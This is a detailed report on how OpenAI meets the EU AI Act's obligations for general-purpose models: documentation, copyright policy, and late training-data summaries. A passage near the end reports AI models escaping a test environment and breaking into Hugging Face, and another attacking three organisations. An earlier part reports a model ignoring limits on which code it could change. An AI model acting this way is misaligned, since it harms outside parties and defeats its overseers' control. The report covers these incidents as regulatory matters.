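# OpenAI's compliance with the EU AI Act's general-purpose model obligations for GPT-5 and later models

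## What the AI Act requires of OpenAI, for which models and from when

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many of those products run, and has applied since 2 August 2025. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5 five days later.

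The European Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. National regulators can ask the AI Office for information about a model but cannot take action against the model's maker under this chapter.

### Which models, and which company

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because that definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on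 a large amount of data typically takes about that much computing.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is over the threshold but falls outside the category because it can only perform a narrow task, transcribing speech. GPT-5 is clearly in the category, and a company's image and video generators may be too.

The duties fall on the model's provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a programming interface or inside an app. A company based outside the EU can be a provider, but it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing the model there.

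OpenAI's training-data summaries name an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, as the provider. This is probably because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it. An EU subsidiary can therefore have its American parent develop a model, market it in Europe under its own name, and count as the provider without needing a representative. This explanation is inferred from the definition. OpenAI did not mention the Irish company when it announced in July 2025 how it planned to comply with the Act.

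### The four duties

Article 53(1) contains the core obligations. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The file covers training, testing and evaluation results, and Annex XI of the Act sets its minimum contents. Among the items that the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists are the model's architecture, its data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The provider must hand the file to the AI Office on request;
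- (b) supply information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They need enough to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets, but it has to offer this information without waiting for a request;
- (c) put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. That law has a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The policy must deal in particular with how the provider finds and respects those opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies";
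- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only (d), the training-data summary, expressly calls for a public document. A provider can fully satisfy (a) without any outsider seeing the technical file, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office obtains. The information under (b) goes to business customers and prospective ones. (c) requires a policy, but Article 53 does not require the provider to publish it. If a member of the public finds that OpenAI has not published a training-data summary that is already due, that is direct evidence of a breach, whereas the absence of a technical file from OpenAI's website is little evidence of one.

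Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from (a) and (b) if they also publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. They must still meet the copyright policy and summary requirements. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and keeps its parameters private, so the exemption does not cover GPT-5.

Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, which very likely includes OpenAI's leading models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the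 model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, but the Commission will not accept existing safeguards as a reason. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

### The dates and the fines

Three dates matter:

- From 2 August 2025, a provider that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market must meet the duties.
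- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce them.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line.

Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the duties in Chapter V applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine breaches. Within the penalties chapter, only Article 101, on fines, was delayed until the Act's general start date in August 2026. The Commission's investigative powers are in another chapter, which began to apply on that same date. A company that marketed a new model in autumn 2025 without a training-data summary was therefore already in breach, although nobody could yet fine it. OpenAI also had to have its technical documentation ready, but the AI Office could not yet back a demand for it with a penalty.

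The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3%, which is €300 million for every €10 billion of turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores a request for information, answers one incorrectly or incompletely, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

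The wording refers to the turnover of "providers" and does not mention parent companies. If OpenAI Ireland is the provider, it is debatable whose turnover counts.

The Commission also prefers other tools to fines. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call "technical compliance dialogues" with providers their first tool of choice and expect, if anything, to intensify them after August 2026. The formal powers, which include restricting a model's availability or having the provider withdraw it from the market, are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Much of the supervision may therefore happen out of public view, and outsiders can infer little about a provider's compliance from the absence of a fine.

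In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked it so that the postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems would take effect before 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The regulation did not change the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55, the fines in Article 101 or any of the three dates for these models.

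It does change the legal standing of codes of practice, and it gives the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. The second change should put ChatGPT under the same supervisor as the OpenAI models it uses.

### When a release counts as a new model

The deadline depends on when a model first reached the market, so it also depends on what counts as one model. AI companies release new versions every few months, and many of them share a common base. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, which gives it its general abilities. They then refine it in post-training, for example to follow instructions or to reason through problems in steps.

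The European Commission's guidelines identify a model by its pre-training run. The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, so these changes do not create a new model.

Suppose a company begins a pre-training run in January 2025 and releases the result in June as Heron 1. It then trains the same base further on mathematics and programming, and in December 2025 it releases Heron 2, which costs more and scores far better on every test. On the Commission's reading, Heron 2 is the same model that came onto the market in June, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to publish a training-data summary covering it. If Heron 2 instead came from a second pre-training run that began in July, it would be a new model, and the company would need the summary, documentation and copyright policy in place when it released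 the model in December.

When OpenAI develops one of its own models further, the name, the jump in ability and the amount of later training don't affect whether the result counts as a new model. The guidelines set a threshold for modifications, one third of the computing that went into the original model, but it applies to other companies that modify someone else's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, states that further development by the original provider is "never a new model".

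The Commission chose this broad reading because developers compress models, merge them and train small ones on the outputs of large ones (distillation), which makes it hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. The rule does not settle every case. If a company gives a small model its own large pre-training run and also trains it on a larger model's outputs, the small model appears to be new under the pre-training test, but the Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider develops a single model.

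The reading also makes compliance harder to check from outside, because the deadline depends on which training run a release came from, and the public often does not know this. For GPT-5, the run determines whether OpenAI owed a summary in August 2025 or has until August 2027.

A provider that treats two releases as one model still has work to do on the later one. Once the duties apply, it must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and update the summary when the template requires it.

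The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment. But it has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now the AI Office is unlikely to challenge a provider that follows them on this point.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

The Act states the duties in general terms. Independent experts drew up a more detailed voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

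The main benefit of signing the Code is a ready-made way to prove compliance. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment at once. Commitments under the Code can still influence the size of a fine.

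Signing the code does not prove compliance, however. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", and the benefits depend on whether the company follows the code. Even full adherence does not create a presumption of conformity, under which a company is legally treated as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The European Union made clear in the Omnibus that harmonised standards confer this status and codes do not. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

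The Code does not cover the public summary of training data required by Article 53(1)(d), for which the AI Office issued a separate template. A company could therefore follow the Code fully and still breach that provision.

MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced its commitment on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, and was the second leading AI company to commit, after France's Mistral AI. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced "our intention to sign", on condition that the AI Board formally approved the current version. The Board's later confirmation met that condition. The AI Office's list of signatories, due on 1 August 2025, formally records who signed.

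Most of the statement is about investment, data centres and education. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," OpenAI wrote, and it urged the EU to consider how its rules might affect the supply of training data. To show that it already worked in the spirit of the Code, the company cited its system cards (safety test reports published with major releases), its framework for managing severe risks, its published evaluation results and its use of outside testers. These all concern safety and model behaviour, and OpenAI did not mention a copyright policy or a summary of training data.

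## Checking the technical documentation and the copyright policy

OpenAI does not have to publish its technical documentation or its copyright policy, so an outsider has to judge them indirectly. An outsider can assess the documentation by finding out what it should contain, comparing that with what OpenAI publishes, and seeing whether OpenAI offers a way to request the rest. OpenAI has described enough of its copyright practices to compare them with most of the Code's copyright chapter.

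### What the technical file should contain

The most detailed guide is the Code's Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents it as a way for companies to compile in one place what Article 53(1)(a) and (b) require. Signatories can use another format, but they must record all the information listed in the form by the time they place a model on the market. They must then update the record when it changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market.

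Some fields need only a name, a date or a link, while others need a short explanation. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture, 400 for the main stages of training and 200 for the reasons behind the key design choices. The provider describes how it obtained and selected its data, and any steps it took to detect illegal content or biases. It also gives the energy used in training in megawatt-hours, or an estimate. It can enter "N/A" if it lacks critical information from a hardware or computing supplier, but should then state what is missing.

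Each field shows whether the answer is for the AI Office, national regulators or downstream providers. The three sometimes get the same fact at different levels of detail. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the other two get a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion.

The three also get access in different ways:

- The AI Office has to ask. Its request must give a legal basis and a purpose, cover only the items it strictly needs, and set a deadline.
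- National regulators go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system that another company has built on the model.
- Downstream providers should get their share without asking. If they need more in order to understand the model or comply with the Act, they can request it, and the model's provider has 14 days to answer, save in exceptional circumstances.

Signatories must publish contact details for requesting the documentation, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, from the Open Data Institute (ODI), criticises this. The ODI, a British non-profit, wants companies to report to the public as well as to regulators and customers.

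### What OpenAI publishes about its models

OpenAI's system cards are the closest public equivalent to the technical documentation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, has a short section on data and training. The table compares that section with the main technical items on the Code's form.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National regulators | Downstream providers | The card's section on data and training |
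|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Description | Description | Description | Not given |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range | Not given |
| Training stages and methods | Description | Description | No access | Partly: reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Sources of data | Categories | Categories | Categories | Broad categories |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | Description | Description | Description | Brief description |
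| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No access | Not given |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | Range | No access | Not given |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No access | Not given |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | No access | Not given |

The answers OpenAI does give are brief. It says that it filters data for quality, reduces the amount of personal information and uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to help keep out harmful material. It also says that its reasoning models learn to think before they reply through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It does not say what other training stages there were or why it chose them.

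Only regulators may see most of the missing items, so their absence from a public document is not evidence of a breach. But when OpenAI signed the Code, it committed to giving downstream providers the architecture and the size range. If the system card does not contain them, customers need to get them some other way.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) lists "model documentation" separately from system cards among the resources the company provides to customers. OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, directs customers to an online form for requesting this documentation. The form meets the commitment to publish a contact point. It is less clear that it meets the commitment to supply information proactively, since customers who fill it in are asking for the information. OpenAI may also send documents to customers unprompted. A company that builds on GPT-5.5 is better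 placed than the public to judge, because it can request the architecture and size range and see what it receives.

The system card is much stronger on testing. OpenAI reports results, some of them unflattering, on requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, medical questions and factual errors. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions, it estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor, for example by ignoring limits on which code it could change, though nearly all of this was low-severity.

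The Act requires the technical file to include evaluation results, so the system card is good evidence that OpenAI has that part of the file. But the Model Documentation Form has no field for these results. The Code of Practice covers the extra documentation for systemic-risk models in its safety and security chapter. A long system card can therefore leave most of the form unanswered.

OpenAI's other main document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), also concerns safety. OpenAI released it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document publicly summarises the safety and security framework that the company maintains under the Code. It covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI defines capability tiers for most of these. In the highest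 tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

The framework sets out company-wide procedures for managing risk, so it is relevant to Article 55 but helps little with Article 53. OpenAI published it almost ten months after the duties began to apply. The published document is only a summary, so its date does not show that the internal framework was late.

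### The copyright chapter, measure by measure

The Code's copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, contains five measures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the company's own practice and confirms that it has signed the Code. OpenAI placed the model on the EU market on 3 September.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility within the company for carrying it out. They are "encouraged" but not required to publish a summary. According to Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the drafters dropped the commitment to public transparency in the third draft and did not restore it.

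OpenAI's help page on the Act lists no copyright policy or summary of one. The July statement does not mention copyright, and describes the Code as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security", leaving out its copyright chapter. Not publishing a policy is not a breach, but it means that rightsholders and other outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has one. The AI Office can find out by requesting it from OpenAI.

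Under Measure 1.2, which covers lawful access, signatories must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. OpenAI's account closely matches the first requirement. OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, "is not designed to circumvent captchas or paywalls" or to reach password-protected content.

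OpenAI's approach to pirate sites matches the Code less closely. OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's "notorious markets" list "as a signal" when deciding which websites' data to exclude. The Code refers to findings by European authorities, and a site that a court in Paris or Milan has ordered blocked may not be on the American list. Because the list is only a signal, OpenAI could also keep data from a listed site, whereas the Code calls for exclusion. OpenAI also describes filtering its training data, while the Code's measure concerns what the crawler collects. OpenAI may well consult European lists too, but its summary does not mention any.

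Measure 1.3 requires signatories' crawlers to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner sets out which crawlers may visit which pages. They must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a picture, once either a standards body has adopted them, or rightsholders use them widely and an EU-level process has produced general agreement on them. OpenAI states that it designed GPTBot to follow robots.txt, including instructions not to use content for training. It names no other protocol. Whether that falls short depends on whether any other protocol has met the Code's conditions.

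The same measure requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and to let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. OpenAI meets the first requirement by publishing GPTBot's identifier and IP addresses on a page for developers. Its training-data summary does not mention a notification service.

Measure 1.4 covers a model's output rather than its training. Signatories commit to use reasonable technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. OpenAI's terms of use have long barred customers from infringing other people's rights. The safeguards are harder to assess. The main table of disallowed-content tests in the GPT-5.5 system card includes categories such as hate, self-harm and extremism, but not copyright. Rightsholders can test the model by trying to make it reproduce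 their work, although a few failed attempts would be only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

The last measure, 1.5, requires a contact point and a way to complain electronically. OpenAI accepts complaints about its compliance with the copyright chapter through the same online form that customers use to request model documentation. It promises to acknowledge and review each complaint but sets no deadline. The Code specifies only "a reasonable time". Only people who have used the form to complain can judge how well the process works.

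### Copies that an opt-out does not reach

The main weakness of this system is that a robots.txt file covers only one website, so it doesn't protect copies of a copyrighted work hosted elsewhere. Suppose a publisher blocks GPTBot from its own site, and a reader uploads one of the publisher's books to a document-sharing service that allows the crawler. GPTBot can copy the book there without disobeying any robots.txt file. This is realistic, since OpenAI's summary names document-hosting services among its most relevant crawled sources. The piracy filter would help only if the service were on the list, and a general-purpose sharing site probably would not be.

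GPT-6 Astra's training data also includes text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A separate organisation gathers these pages with its own crawler, so the archive may include pages from a publisher that has blocked only GPTBot. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply GPTBot opt-outs to such datasets "where those signals are available for domains listed in the datasets". If it does this thoroughly, the publisher's own pages get some protection, but the uploaded book stays in the data because it is on someone else's domain.

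OpenAI says its crawled data covers roughly March 2013 to May 2026. A site owner who opted out in 2025 may have had pages copied years earlier, and OpenAI does not explain whether it removes those pages after an opt-out.

Metadata embedded in a file could solve part of this, since it can stay with the file when it is copied. Until a metadata standard meets the Code's conditions, a signatory can comply fully with Measure 1.3 and still train on works whose owners have opted out. The company still bears the legal risk, because the Code preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner" and leaves copyright law fully applicable to material that third parties have scraped. Its opening recitals also state that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

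The courts must decide how far the text and data mining exception protects AI developers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, delivered a non-binding opinion on the exception on 3 November 2026.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office can see information that outsiders cannot, and it began requesting it soon after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked companies with systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

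Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, distinguishes two sets of EU requests. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered protecting models against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. These topics fall under Article 55.

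In the second set of requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, which falls under Article 53. Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. However, a Commission spokesman told MLex that the requests to these companies covered safety and security as well as training (Borak, 2026).

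It is not publicly known whether OpenAI received the copyright questions. The Commission confirmed contact with OpenAI about cybersecurity but, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, did not say whether the company was on the list of recipients. Inclusion would have been a bad sign, given how the Commission chose the recipients. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has either approved OpenAI's copyright policy or found fault with it.

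More is known about the safety questions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

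The Commission later sent both companies follow-up questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

OpenAI has replied, but neither the company nor the Commission has published the answers. In early December a Commission spokesperson said officials were "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

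Any such case faces a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's framework partly supports that argument, since it extends the company's risk procedures to certain internal uses where the model might evade oversight. Either way, the reported questions about the incidents fall under Article 55, and the Commission could settle them without examining OpenAI's copyright policy or most of its technical file.

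## Checking which models have a training-data summary and when it appeared

Outsiders can check for the training-data summary directly because it has to be public. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to publish the summary no later than when it places the model on the EU market. The summary must appear on the provider's official website and on all of the model's public distribution channels.

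### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it described the training data in one sentence of the system card. It named three broad sources: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI did not give the amount of data, the latest collection date, the large public datasets or the most relevant websites, all of which have fields in the template.

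That month, Euractiv's Maximilian Henning reported that GPT-5 appeared to lack both a summary and a copyright policy, according to an unsigned article, *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). In December the think tank Open Future made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all of which had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests two possible motives. The companies may have been delaying until August 2026, each waiting for another to publish first, or they may have been reluctant to show that they all train on essentially the same public data.

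In December, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also scored OpenAI poorly on training data. The report, part of the center's Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave the company one point across 20 indicators, for naming its crawler and explaining how to block it. This is weak evidence on the AI Act because the index assessed o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI released both before August 2025, so it has until 2027 to publish their summaries. The report does show that OpenAI had used nearly the same words as the GPT-5 sentence for those two models, before the duty to publish a summary began. OpenAI used them again in its *GPT-5.6* system card in 2026, so the sentence is standard text.

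By March 2026 other developers had shown that the template was manageable. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five published summaries and passed four, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and presumed that these companies were exploiting a "legal gray area" before enforcement began.

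The duty was clear by then, but it was still uncertain which models it covered. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, from early 2026, reports that the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate obligations.

OpenAI began publishing training-data summaries in June. Its help page, *EU AI Act*, did not mention them on 3 June. By 26 June, OpenAI had added a line to the Chinese-language version of the page, *欧盟 AI 法案*, stating that it publishes summaries under Article 53(1)(d).

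### How late the summaries were

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running list of training-data summaries from all providers, called *GPAI Training Transparency*. As of early December 2026, it lists seven from OpenAI, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and two image generators, GPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare.

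The table gives the dates for four of them. Most come from the summaries, including OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The June date for GPT-5.5 comes from AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), and both dates for Luna come from the lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

| Model | Market date | Date on the summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days late |
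| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 64 days late |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day early |

These gaps are approximate because OpenAI dates each summary by its last update, which may be later than its first publication. For GPT-5.5, the lab recorded a summary last updated on 26 June and evaluated it on 9 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is now dated 29 July but still labelled "v1", so OpenAI changed the document without changing the version number or indicating what it changed. The "v1" label on the GPT-5.2 summary is therefore poor evidence that the summary first appeared on 30 July.

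Based on the help page, if OpenAI published no summaries elsewhere before 3 June, the summary for GPT-5.2 was at least 174 days late and the one for GPT-5.5 at least 41 days late. Luna's summary could have been on time if OpenAI replaced an earlier version on 23 July. But the date Luna went on the market is also uncertain, because OpenAI first previewed the GPT-5.6 models to a limited group of partners. If any of those partners were in the EU, the summary was due earlier.

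The lab's page on GPT-5.5 gives the model's release date as 7 August 2025, which would mean the summary appeared long after the model. This is probably a mistake, because GPT-5 was released on that date. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's release date as 23 April 2026, which matches the system card.

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a breach. OpenAI says that it put the model on the market after August 2025 and did not make it by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI had until 2027 to comply.

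Three of the four dates fall in the six weeks before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. This fits Open Future's suggestion that companies were buying time. Pressure from the AI Office may also have contributed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office spent the preceding year in technical compliance dialogues with providers.

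GPT-6 Astra came out after the powers took effect, and its summary was on time. OpenAI gives 6 August as the latest date for the model's training data, so it completed the form within four weeks of that date. The work involved therefore seems unlikely to explain the long delays for earlier models.

### Where OpenAI puts them

OpenAI links to the summaries from its help page on the AI Act. Readers of GPT-5.5's release page or system card would have to know that the summary exists and look for it elsewhere. The lab complains that OpenAI links to the summary in only one place, away from the model's other documentation. Publishing it on the company's website meets one of the notice's requirements, but a single link on a help page probably does not meet the requirement to use all of the model's public distribution channels.

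This has already misled at least one writer. The unsigned article recounting Euractiv's report, published around 31 July 2026, was written as if OpenAI had published no summary. The lab had evaluated the summary for GPT-5.5 three weeks earlier, and Maynard, who keeps an independent dataset of these documents, had also collected it by then.

Other providers' summaries can be hard to find too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. The summaries have no common format or location, so a failed search does not prove that one is missing. The risk of overlooking one is smaller for OpenAI because it collects its summaries on a single page.

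### The models on the missing list

The lab could not find a summary for 46 models that it believes need one. Four are OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss and Sora 2), 14 are Google's and six are Anthropic's. The lab calls its analysis preliminary and asks readers to send in any summaries it has missed.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download, on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. The open-source exemption does not cover the training-data summary. OpenAI could avoid the immediate deadline only if gpt-oss continued a model already on the market. OpenAI would have difficulty showing this for models with their own sizes and published parameters, unless the AI Office accepts that training a small model on a larger one's outputs makes the two a single model. Unless OpenAI can make such an argument, the gpt-oss summary is well over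 a year late.

It is unclear whether Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI launched in autumn 2025, already needs a training-data summary. It would have to be a general-purpose model, which the Commission's rule of thumb suggests it is if its training used enough computing. It would also have to be a new model rather than a further development of the original Sora, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI has published too little about Sora 2's training to settle either point.

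OpenAI's help page, in the version online in late November 2026, gives no reason for the absence of any of these summaries.

### Whether GPT-5 is a new model

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are on none of the lab's lists, either of models with summaries or of models missing them. The oldest OpenAI model with a summary the lab has found is GPT-5.2. As far as the public record shows, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 has one. The lab does not explain why it left them off the missing list. It may have put GPT-5 among the models with a 2027 deadline, which it excluded from its count in August, or it may not have assessed GPT-5.

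OpenAI could argue that GPT-5's training-data summary is not due until August 2027 because the model shares a pre-training run with one that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. This defence is an inference, since neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said that GPT-5 qualifies for the later deadline.

OpenAI has provided a training-data summary for GPT-5.2, which it says does not modify an earlier model, but not for the two models just before it. This pattern is the best evidence that OpenAI regarded GPT-5.2 as its first large new pre-training run after the rules took effect, although neglect of older models could produce the same pattern.

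The GPT-5.2 summary, however, gives weak evidence that GPT-5 is not legally a version of an earlier GPT-4 model. In its list of the general-purpose models that generated synthetic training data, OpenAI names GPT-5 separately from "GPT-4 family models". A separate entry would be odd if GPT-5 were a version of one of them, but OpenAI may just have used product names.

Under the guidelines, GPT-5's release after 2 August 2025 does not by itself mean that its training-data summary was due at once, although critics generally treat the release date as decisive. When the template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might present new versions as incremental updates to extend the grace period.

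The AI Office can settle this by asking OpenAI which pre-training run produced GPT-5. If the run was new, the summary was 485 days late on 5 December 2026. If GPT-5.1 came from the same run, a single summary could cover both models.

### What "all subsequent releases" covers

In the summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data apply to the named model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This may explain why some models have no summary of their own. OpenAI's list includes a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, but not for GPT-5.4. OpenAI may regard GPT-5.4 as a later release of GPT-5.2 and Nano as a separate model.

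The clause could also explain why Sol and Terra have no separate summaries. The lab suggests that Luna might be the base model for Sol, in which case OpenAI would need a separate summary for Sol only if the two differed significantly. This is doubtful. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI charged five times as much for Sol as for Luna, which suggests that Sol is larger, and developers do not usually build a large model from a small one. More likely, OpenAI built Sol and Terra from GPT-5.5 or another large model and gave Luna its own pre-training run. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes or how it trained them, so this is also an inference.

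If that explanation is right, OpenAI did not owe new summaries for Sol and Terra, and listing them as missing applies a stricter standard than the Commission's. The lab says it aims to treat such models as separate in future because they are so advanced and pose systemic risks. Neither factor determines whether a model is new under the guidelines. But if Sol came from a new training run, OpenAI has been in breach since Sol's release.

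GPT-6.2 Astra has no training-data summary of its own. If the model came from a new pre-training run, OpenAI had to publish one at release. If it was built on GPT-6 Astra, as its name suggests, the existing summary can cover it, but OpenAI still has to keep that summary accurate.

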